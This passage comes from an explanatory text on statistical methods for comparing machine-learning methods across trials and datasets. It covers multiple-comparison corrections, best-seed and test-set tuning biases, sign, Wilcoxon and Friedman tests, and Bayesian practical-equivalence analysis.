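| A to C | 0.7 | 0.85 | Stop |

The result is A, B and C, the same as Gupta's set. D is eliminated because the threshold falls as weaker methods are removed. The first threshold of 1.04 would have kept D, which is 1.0 below A.

The procedure also gives each method a p-value, which is the largest p-value from any test up to and including the one that would remove it. In one of Hansen and colleagues' illustrations, the test for removing the third model has a p-value of 0.02, but an earlier test had 0.04, so the third model's p-value is 0.04. A method is in the 95% set if its p-value is at least 0.05, but this p-value is not the probability that the method is the best.

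The original paper had two versions of the procedure, one based on the largest gap between two models and the other on the largest gap between a model and the average. *Corrigendum to "The Model Confidence Set"* (Hansen, Nason and Lunde, 2014) reports a programming error in some of the original simulations and recommends the first version, which gives smaller sets with proper coverage.

Kim and Ramdas object that the model confidence set tends to be very wide in practice and slow to compute. To test whether a method is the best, they propose using half the data to find its strongest rival and the other half to compare the two with an ordinary one-sided test. Since the choice of rival uses separate data, it doesn't distort the test. The guarantee is for large samples, so the approach is better suited to thousands of test examples scored by fixed models than to ten training runs, which would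 leave only five trials for the comparison, too few for the test.

For a table with ten trials per method, Hsu's intervals seem the most useful of these procedures. Computing them takes only the means and one pooled standard deviation. The intervals give the same set of methods that could be best as Gupta's rule, and also show how much accuracy one could lose by choosing the wrong method.

### Variants and seeds that the table leaves out

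Readers can rely on any of these corrections only if they know how many comparisons the researchers made. Suppose a team develops ten variants of a new method, runs ten trials of each, and publishes only the variant with the highest mean. If all ten variants are exactly as good as the baseline and every mean has a standard error of 0.25, the published variant will beat the baseline by 0.38 points on average. If the runs are independent, this lead will be significant in an uncorrected one-sided test about 25% of the time.

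The team could correct for all ten variants, but it would be simpler to choose one and then run ten new trials of it and the baseline. A test that uses only the new trials needs no correction for the choice. However, if the test set stays the same, any advantage the variant has on those particular examples carries over to the new trials.

Reporting the best seed exaggerates accuracy by much more, because single runs vary more than means. The best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. In the invented example, A's best run scored 86.0, which is 1.2 points above its mean and 1.7 above B's mean. Comparing two methods by their best seeds is fair only if both had the same number of runs. With a standard deviation of 0.78, the best of 20 runs beats the best of five by 0.55 points on average, even when the methods are identical.

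The gap between the best run and the average can be very large when training is unstable. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained a language model on arithmetic problems with rewards assigned at random. In one set of 16 runs, accuracy rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in the best run, but by only 4.5 points on average. A paper that reported only the best run would have misled readers about what this training usually does.

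### Tuning on the test set

Salzberg argues that researchers should count every adjustment to a method as a separate experiment. If they try ten settings on the test data, they should apply a Bonferroni correction and use a significance level of 0.005 instead of 0.05. In practice, hardly anyone keeps track of how many settings they have tried.

If researchers choose a setting because it suits a particular test set, running more trials on that set won't reveal the problem. The setting will have the same advantage in all ten trials, so the mean will be too high and the standard error will look normal.

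The remedy is to set aside part of the training data for tuning. Researchers can then try as many settings as they like, provided they make every decision before they see the test results. Salzberg cites Flexer, who surveyed 43 papers in leading neural-network journals and found that only three used separate data for tuning. In the rest, the researchers either did not explain how they chose their settings or chose them after using the test set.

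Salzberg also describes a check that David Jensen proposed for an entire search for the most accurate classifier. Researchers copy the dataset, replace the class labels with random ones, and run the same search. Since there is nothing to learn, any accuracy above chance comes from the search. Repeating this many times shows how high a score the search can produce by luck. The check requires an automated search, because a person can't easily repeat months of informal adjustments.

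### Baselines with less tuning

A comparison is unfair if only the new method is tuned, even when the tuning and test data are completely separate. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each has ten settings whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If researchers find the best setting for the new method and leave the baseline at a typical one, the new method will lead by about half a point.

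A significance test cannot detect that only one method was tuned, because the tuned method really is more accurate than the untuned baseline, and more trials will only confirm the difference. A method includes its tuning procedure, so the experiment has compared one method with a weakened version of another.

*What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (Kim, Hwang and Park, 2026) combines careful correction for multiple comparisons with unequal tuning. It compares ten recommender systems, which predict what users will like, and applies Holm's procedure within each column of the table. Marks identify systems that are significantly better than all four baselines in one group, or than all nine other systems. The tests use individual users' scores, with three seeds per system.

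All ten systems run at their recommended settings. Separately, Kim and colleagues add a new training component to one of them and search over two settings for each dataset. Among the combinations that keep a conventional measure within 5% of its original value, they choose the one that scores best on a measure that penalizes recommending disliked items. The penalized score rises by 26% on one dataset and 187% on another. They present this as a test of whether the measure is useful for training, not as a new method, and the search probably doesn't explain gains that large. It could easily explain a half-point lead like A's, so a paper reporting such a lead should state how many combinations it tried for each method and try as many for the baselines.

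### Comparisons by other researchers

Some of the missing comparisons are in other people's unpublished work. Salzberg imagines 100 teams that separately compare the same two methods, which are equally good. About five teams will find a difference at the 5% level and about one at the 1% level. If only those teams publish, readers will see a few results that are statistically significant but false, even though the teams worked carefully. No correction within a single paper would account for the other teams' comparisons.

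Drug researchers guard against this by repeating a study on new patients. Public benchmark datasets are usually fixed, so repeating an experiment with the same settings and seeds gives the same result. Using new seeds or a new split can show whether a result depended on a lucky run, but testing whether it depended on the particular examples in the dataset requires new data.

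## Comparing methods across many datasets

Most accuracy tables cover several datasets because researchers want to know whether a result holds beyond one. A table with ten datasets can support three claims about methods A and B, and each claim needs a different kind of test.

| Claim | What counts as one observation | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| A is better on this dataset | A trial on that dataset | A test of that dataset's trials, corrected if the table makes many such claims |
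| A is better on all, or at least some number, of these datasets | A trial, with one p-value per dataset | A test that combines the p-values |
| A tends to be better on datasets of this kind | A dataset | A test of the mean leads, one per dataset |

### Testing every cell

Suppose researchers compare A with five baselines on ten datasets and test each difference separately, for a total of 50 tests. If no two methods differ, an average of 2.5 tests will still be significant at the 5% level, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is 92%. When the methods' trials are unrelated, the five tests on each dataset still share A's mean, which lowers this chance to about 84%.

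Authors who want to identify which baselines A beats on which datasets have to correct for all 50 tests. The Bonferroni threshold is then 0.001, which is hard to meet with ten trials. The paired t-statistic in the invented example, 4.23, would fall short of the required 4.30. If A's true lead were half a point, the test would detect it only about half the time, compared with 99% without the correction. Holm's procedure starts from the same threshold, so it helps only after another comparison has met that threshold.

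### Counting bold cells and significant wins

Many papers instead summarize the table by counting, such as by noting that a new method is in bold on eight of ten datasets. Such a count doesn't test whether the method is better, because bold cells are common even when all the methods are equally good. With six equally good methods and independent runs, the boldface rule puts each method in bold about 83% of the time. Each method would therefore be in bold on about eight of the ten datasets on average, and would have a 16% chance of being in bold on all ten.

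Counting only significant wins and losses can discard evidence. The usual reason for doing so is that a nonsignificant win may be luck. But if A beats B on each of 1,000 independent datasets, never significantly, luck could explain any one of the wins but not all of them. Demšar (2006) gives this example in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, which also reviews five years of papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning and finds counts of significant wins and losses in 4% to 16% of the relevant papers each year.

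Ordinary tables lose information in the same way. Suppose A's true accuracy is half a point higher than B's on all ten datasets, with unrelated runs and the spreads in the invented example. Each test has 34% power, so a typical paper would report three or four wins and six or seven "ties". But A would have the higher mean on about nine of the ten datasets. If the methods were equally good, A would lead on nine or more only about 1% of the time.

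The count can also be too high, because some of the significant wins may be false findings.

### A lower bound on the number of improvements

Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, recommend a count that does come with a guarantee. The method, by the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller, supports statements of the form "A is better on at least u of these N datasets" with 95% confidence:

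1. Compute a one-sided p-value for each dataset and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. For u = 1, 2, 3 and so on, test the null hypothesis that A is better on fewer than u datasets.
3. Stop at the first u for which the test is not significant. The bound is the last u before it.

Step 2 has two versions. The Bonferroni version multiplies the u-th smallest p-value by N − u + 1. If A is better on exactly u − 1 datasets, the u smallest p-values must include at least one from the N − u + 1 datasets without an improvement. The chance that any p-value from those datasets falls at or below a given threshold is at most N − u + 1 times that threshold. This bound holds even if the datasets are dependent. The Fisher version sets aside the u − 1 smallest p-values and checks whether the product of the rest is smaller than chance would produce. It requires independent datasets but is often more powerful.

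Dror and colleagues use both to compare two parsers, Mate and Redshift, which are programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. Mate was more accurate in all seven genres of English text, with p-values of 0.005, 0.038, 0.082, 0.091, 0.097, 0.098 and 0.166. The p-values in the table below are derived from these seven.

| Mate is better in at least | Bonferroni version | Fisher version |
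|---|---|---|
| 1 genre | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| 2 genres | 0.23 | 0.004 |
| 3 genres | 0.41 | 0.012 |
| 4 genres | 0.36 | 0.024 |
| 5 genres | 0.29 | 0.045 |
| 6 genres | 0.20 | 0.083 |

A simple count gives two significant results, while the Bonferroni bound is one and the Fisher bound is five. The Fisher bound can reach five because the nonsignificant p-values are all fairly low, which would be unlikely if Mate had no advantage in those genres. The analysis does not show which five genres they are. Dror and colleagues use Holm's procedure to identify specific genres, and it selects only news magazines.

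The Fisher bound is unsafe when datasets overlap. Dror and colleagues ran simulations of 100 comparisons between equally good methods, with positive correlations within two groups of 33 comparisons. The Fisher version wrongly found at least one improvement in 23.4% of the simulations, and the Bonferroni version did so in 4.6%. The parser p-values also come from resampling test sentences, so they apply only to the parsers as trained and don't account for variation from retraining. For repeated trials, researchers could use p-values from the paired t-test instead.

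Like a claim to beat every baseline, a claim that A is better on every dataset needs no correction if all the tests are significant. But even if A really is better on all ten datasets and each test has 80% power, all ten tests will be significant in only 11% of experiments.

### Why the dataset becomes the unit

Ten trials on each of ten datasets give 100 paired differences. The ten differences from one dataset share whatever makes that dataset suit A or B, so they are not independent evidence about datasets of this kind. Putting all 100 into one t-test would therefore violate the test's assumption of independence.

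Let τ be the standard deviation of A's true lead from one dataset to another, and s the standard deviation of the paired differences within a dataset. With k datasets and n trials on each, the variance of the overall average lead is

τ²/k + s²/(kn)

If s is 0.374, as in the invented example, and τ is 1 point, the standard error is 0.32 points. A t-test on all 100 differences would use a standard error of about 0.10 points. If A and B were equally good on average over such datasets, this test would give a significant result in favor of A about 30% of the time instead of 5%.

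Running 100 trials per dataset instead of ten would lower the true standard error only from 0.318 to 0.316, whereas adding ten more datasets would lower it to 0.23. For a claim about datasets of this kind, adding datasets is a better use of computing time than adding trials.

The simplest correct approach is to reduce each dataset to a single number, A's mean lead, and test those ten numbers. This also avoids the problem of overlapping random splits because, as Demšar points out, the splits are used only to estimate the mean on each dataset. The test's variance comes from the differences between datasets, which are usually independent.

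### The sign and Wilcoxon tests over datasets

Suppose the researchers in the invented example repeat their comparison of A and B on nine more datasets and get these mean leads, in points:

| Dataset | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of A | 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Rank by size | 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 9 |

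The sign test applies the earlier coin test to datasets instead of trials. A wins on eight of the ten datasets, so the one-sided p-value is 0.055. Nine wins would have given 0.011. In the parser comparison, Mate wins in all seven genres, so the p-value is 1/128, or 0.008. This is good evidence that Mate tends to be better across genres like these, even though the difference was significant in only one genre under Holm's procedure.

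The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the ranks. B's two wins have ranks 2 and 5, which add up to 7. Of the 1,024 possible sign patterns, 19 give B a total of 7 or less, so the one-sided p-value is 0.019. A paired t-test on the ten leads gives t = 2.60 and a p-value of 0.014.

Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon test over the t-test for three reasons:

- A point of accuracy may not mean the same thing on different datasets. The t-test treats all points as equal, while the Wilcoxon test assumes only that a larger lead counts for more.
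- The t-test needs roughly normal leads unless there are about 30 datasets or more, and a smaller number is too few to check for normality.
- One extreme dataset can inflate the standard error. If A's lead on dataset 6 were 21 points instead of 2.1, the t-test's p-value would rise to 0.12, while the Wilcoxon p-value would stay at 0.019.

Demšar's worked example compares the decision-tree program C4.5 with a version that tunes the minimum number of examples in a leaf. Over 14 datasets, the ranks add up to 93 for the tuned version and 12 for the original. A two-sided test at the 5% level requires the smaller sum to be at most 21, so the tuned version is significantly better. It wins on 11 of the 14 datasets, counting one of the two ties as a win. According to his table of critical values, 11 wins are also significant in a two-sided sign test, but the exact p-value is 0.057.

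Demšar also compared the tests on real data. He repeatedly drew ten datasets from a collection of 40 and varied how strongly the draw favored one of two methods. The Wilcoxon test gave significant results more often than the t-test in almost all cases, and the sign test was much weaker than either. This is only indirect evidence of power, because nobody knows which of the significant results were correct. Demšar acknowledges this and argues that the right answer depends on what kind of difference the researcher wants to measure.

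The Wilcoxon test assumes symmetric differences across datasets, as it does across repeated trials, so the sign test is safer when the differences are clearly skewed.

### Friedman ranks and the Nemenyi critical difference

With more than two methods, Demšar recommends starting with the Friedman test, which checks whether there are any differences at all:

1. On each dataset, rank the k methods from 1 for the best to k for the worst. Tied methods each get the average of their ranks.
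2. Average each method's ranks over the N datasets.
3. Test whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain.

If Rⱼ is the average rank of method j, the Friedman statistic is

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × ( ΣRⱼ² − k(k + 1)²/4 )

This version is too conservative, so Demšar prefers a refinement by Iman and Davenport:

F = (N − 1)χ² / (N(k − 1) − χ²)

which has k − 1 and (k − 1)(N − 1) degrees of freedom. If it is significant, the Nemenyi test compares every pair of methods. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are at least this far apart:

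critical difference = q × √( k(k + 1) / (6N) )

For six methods, q is 2.850 at the 5% level. With ten datasets, the critical difference in average rank is 2.850 × √(42/60), or 2.38. That is nearly half the five-rank gap between a method that always ranks first and one that always ranks last.

Suppose methods A to F have average ranks of 1.9, 2.8, 3.3, 3.9, 4.3 and 4.8 over the ten datasets. Then χ² is 15.9 and F is 4.2, well above the threshold of 2.42, so the methods differ. But the Nemenyi test separates only A from E and F. Halving the critical difference would take 40 datasets.

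A paper about a new method usually needs only the comparisons between that method and the others. With five comparisons instead of 15, the Bonferroni correction gives a q of 2.576 and a critical difference of 2.16. Demšar illustrates the effect of this choice with four versions of C4.5 on 14 datasets. The Friedman test is significant, but no pair differs significantly at the 5% level under the Nemenyi test. Comparing the three tuned versions only with the original gives one significant improvement under Bonferroni and two under Holm.

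Demšar also introduced the critical difference diagram, which places the methods along a line by average rank and uses bars to join those that the test does not find significantly different. The bars can overlap, so a method may be joined to both a better group and a worse one. Demšar warns against concluding that it belongs to both groups, because the data are insufficient to show which one it belongs to.

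### When other methods change the result for two

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, object that the Nemenyi test's result for two methods depends on which other methods are compared. In their first example, A and B each win on ten of 20 datasets, always by 30 points, so no test of these two alone could favor either. But when three more methods are added, the average ranks of A and B differ by 1.5, which exceeds the critical difference of 1.4, so the difference is significant under the Nemenyi test.

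Something similar can happen when a paper includes weaker variants of its own method. Suppose a new method always beats its four variants, and each variant beats baseline B whenever the new method does. When the new method wins, B comes last, five ranks behind. When B wins, the new method comes second, one rank behind. If the new method beats B on six of ten datasets, their average ranks are 1.4 and 4.0. This difference of 2.6 would be significant under the Nemenyi test, although the sign test gives a p-value of 0.38.

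Including more methods in a comparison can also hide a real difference between two of them. Benavoli and colleagues simulated two methods that clearly differed in quality, alongside three much better ones, on 20 datasets. The sign test on the two weaker methods had a power of 0.94, while the rank-based test had a power of 0.046. The three strong methods never ranked between the two weaker ones, so they added nothing to the difference in ranks but raised the critical difference by a factor of √5.

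The effect also appears in real results. Benavoli and colleagues compared naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, with an extension called hidden naive Bayes on 54 datasets. From a pool of seven methods, they formed every group of four that included both. The difference between the two was significant in seven of the ten groups and not in the other three, although their accuracies never changed. The Wilcoxon test on the pair gives a p-value of 0.0002 regardless of the group.

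They recommend testing each pair with the Wilcoxon or sign test and correcting for the number of pairs. This seems right and takes little extra work. The correction still depends on the number of comparisons, but the accuracies of the other methods no longer affect the p-value for A and B. Holm's procedure controls the family-wise error rate by itself, so the Friedman test doesn't need to be significant first.

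### Two large comparisons

In *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?*, Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues (2014) tested 179 programs from 17 families of methods on 121 datasets. Nearly all the datasets came from the UCI repository, then the standard public source. Random forests, which combine many randomized decision trees, came first with an average rank of 32.9 and a mean accuracy of 82.0%. The best support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest margin, had an average rank of 36.8 and a mean accuracy of 81.8%.

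Paired t-tests found a significant difference between the top program and only two of the next nine. The top two programs were versions of the same random forest and differed in little more than their random seeds. For most programs with adjustable settings, Fernández-Delgado and colleagues trained on half of each dataset, used the other half to choose the settings, and then cross-validated on the whole dataset. The test examples had therefore already influenced the settings, which may have favored methods with more settings to tune.

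Wainer (2016), in *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets*, revisited the question with fewer methods and more careful tuning. He criticized the earlier study for using t-tests, apparently without a correction for multiple comparisons, and used the Friedman and Nemenyi tests instead. He also added gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the previous ones. The earlier study had left it out because the program did not work with more than two classes.

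Random forests again had the best average rank, 3.04, followed by support vector machines with 3.36 and gradient boosting with 3.41. The Nemenyi test found no significant differences among these three, but each differed significantly from the fourth method, a small neural network. Both studies are now too old to guide the choice of method, but they show that even a large collection of datasets may do little to settle the order of the top methods.

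### Wins or average accuracy

In the 2014 study, the best random forest beat the best support vector machine on 56 datasets, lost on 55 and tied on ten. The two were nearly even in wins, but the random forest's leads added up to 193.8 points and the support vector machine's to 139.8, because the random forest tended to win by more. A test that uses only win counts discards the size of these leads, and average ranks discard most of that information.

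Demšar replies that an average lets an excellent result on one dataset make up for poor results on many others, and that most researchers would prefer a method that does well on as many problems as possible. The same gain in percentage points can also remove different shares of the errors. Going from 99.0% to 99.5% removes half of them, while going from 60.0% to 60.5% removes about one in 80.

The better summary depends on the user. Someone who must choose a method for one new problem, and can't compare several on it, may care most about how often each method wins. A company that will run the same method on hundreds of similar problems should care about the total number of errors, so an average in accuracy points is easier to defend. Authors can serve both by reporting the lead on every dataset next to the test result.

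### Whether benchmark datasets are a sample

All these tests assume that the datasets are a random sample from some population, but benchmark collections are not. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues report criticism that the choice of datasets can bias a comparison and that the UCI repository was never meant as a complete and reliable testing framework. They responded by using nearly the whole repository, which prevents them from picking favorable datasets but does not make the repository representative of the problems people face.

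Wainer says that his conclusions generalize if one accepts that his datasets are a random sample of what practitioners will find "in the wild". But 65 of the original datasets had more than two classes, and he turned them into two-class problems by sorting the class names and assigning them alternately to two groups, which created problems that few practitioners will meet.

Datasets may not be independent. In the 2014 collection, some entries are different tasks built on the same data. One set of bridge records supplies five of the 121 datasets, and one set of fetal heart recordings supplies two. A method that suits the bridge records may get five wins from one piece of evidence. It would be more cautious to count each source of data once, using the method's average lead across the tasks from that source.

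Deliberately selecting which datasets to report is worse. If two methods are equally good, each will win on about ten of 20 datasets, so an author who runs all 20 and reports only the favorable ones can show ten wins out of ten, for which the sign test gives a p-value of 0.001. Authors can guard against this suspicion by using a published collection in full or by stating in advance which datasets qualify. Even then, the result is evidence only about datasets like those in the collection.

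### Bayesian tests and practical equivalence

Extra datasets, like extra trials, can make even a trivial advantage statistically significant. In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) argue that researchers should give up significance tests and instead calculate the probability that one method is better by an amount that matters. They treat two methods as practically equivalent if their accuracies differ by less than 1 percentage point, so the region of practical equivalence runs from −1 to 1.

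A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each lead is before the experiment. Combining the prior with the results gives a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each lead is afterward. For a single dataset, *Time for a Change* uses a prior that favors no particular lead. The posterior is then the same t distribution that Nadeau and Bengio's corrected test uses, centered on the observed lead.

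If we treat the ten original trials of A and B as independent, the probability that the methods are practically equivalent is 99.9%, which agrees with the earlier equivalence test. If the trials were random splits with two thirds of the data used for training, the probability would be 94%.

Benavoli and colleagues tested ten pairs of methods on 54 datasets, for a total of 540 comparisons. They drew a conclusion whenever its posterior probability was above 95%.

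| Corrected t-test | Practically different | Practically equivalent | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant (199) | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant (341) | 0 | 74 | 267 |

The main gain from the Bayesian test is that it showed the methods to be practically equivalent in 74 comparisons. An equivalence test with the same margin could also show this, so the advantage comes as much from setting a margin as from the Bayesian method.

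To draw conclusions beyond the datasets at hand, they use a hierarchical model with three levels:

1. The trials on each dataset vary around that dataset's true lead, with an allowance for overlapping training sets.
2. The true leads on different datasets vary around an overall average lead.
3. Prior distributions describe the overall average and the amount of variation.

The model fits all the levels together, so it uses information that the Wilcoxon test discards. A lead measured imprecisely on a small dataset counts for less. The model also pulls each dataset's estimated lead toward the average across datasets, which makes the estimates more accurate overall. It can also predict the lead on a new dataset from the same population.

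A statistically significant difference between classifiers can be too small to matter in practice. For the decision-tree program J48 and a slightly modified version, the Wilcoxon test over the 54 datasets gives a p-value that rounds to 0.000, but the hierarchical model gives a probability that rounds to 1 that the two are practically equivalent.

When the model compares naive Bayes with an extension called AODE, it gives a probability of 0.72 that AODE is practically better and 0.28 that the two are practically equivalent. The 0.72 is the probability that AODE winning by more than a point is the most likely of the three possible outcomes, not the probability that it does so on the next dataset. In the data, AODE led by more than a point on 24 of the 54 datasets, trailed by more than a point on three, and was within a point of naive Bayes on the other 27.

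The margin also needs a justification. Wainer derived his by training good methods on one half of each dataset, testing them on the other half, and then swapping the halves. The median difference between the two error rates was 1.12 points, and he treated smaller differences as practically irrelevant. With this margin, the probability of practical equivalence ranges from 0.64 to 0.83 across pairs of his top three methods. He calls these probabilities high, but all are well below 0.95. His margin is also questionable because it measures how noisy a single test is. A lead smaller than that noise can still save a user many errors over thousands of predictions.

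*Time for a Change* further suggests that Bayesian researchers usually need not worry about multiple comparisons, since exact equality is hardly ever true. This goes too far when a table is used to pick the best method. If researchers analyze each pair separately, with priors that favor no particular lead, and then report the most impressive of 50 results, that result is still likely to be exaggerated by luck. Benavoli and colleagues mention a hierarchical model that covers all the methods at once and pulls their estimates toward each other as a possible remedy, but leave it to future research.

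### Procedures in recent benchmarks

Recent papers use different procedures. *TabArena* (2025) uses corrected Wilcoxon tests, while *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2026) applies Holm's procedure to each column separately, which controls the family-wise error rate within each column but not across the whole grid.

Some papers also still count significant wins. *Beyond Distribution Estimation* (2026), for example, reports 136 wins, 59 ties and no losses. If there were no real differences, two-sided tests at the 5% level would produce about five wins and five losses in 195 comparisons, so chance cannot explain this record. But there may be fewer than 136 real improvements, and the 59 ties may include small leads in either direction. The 195 comparisons are also not independent, because they all involve the same new method. Given the mean lead over each competitor on each dataset, readers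 could run a sign or Wilcoxon test for any competitor.
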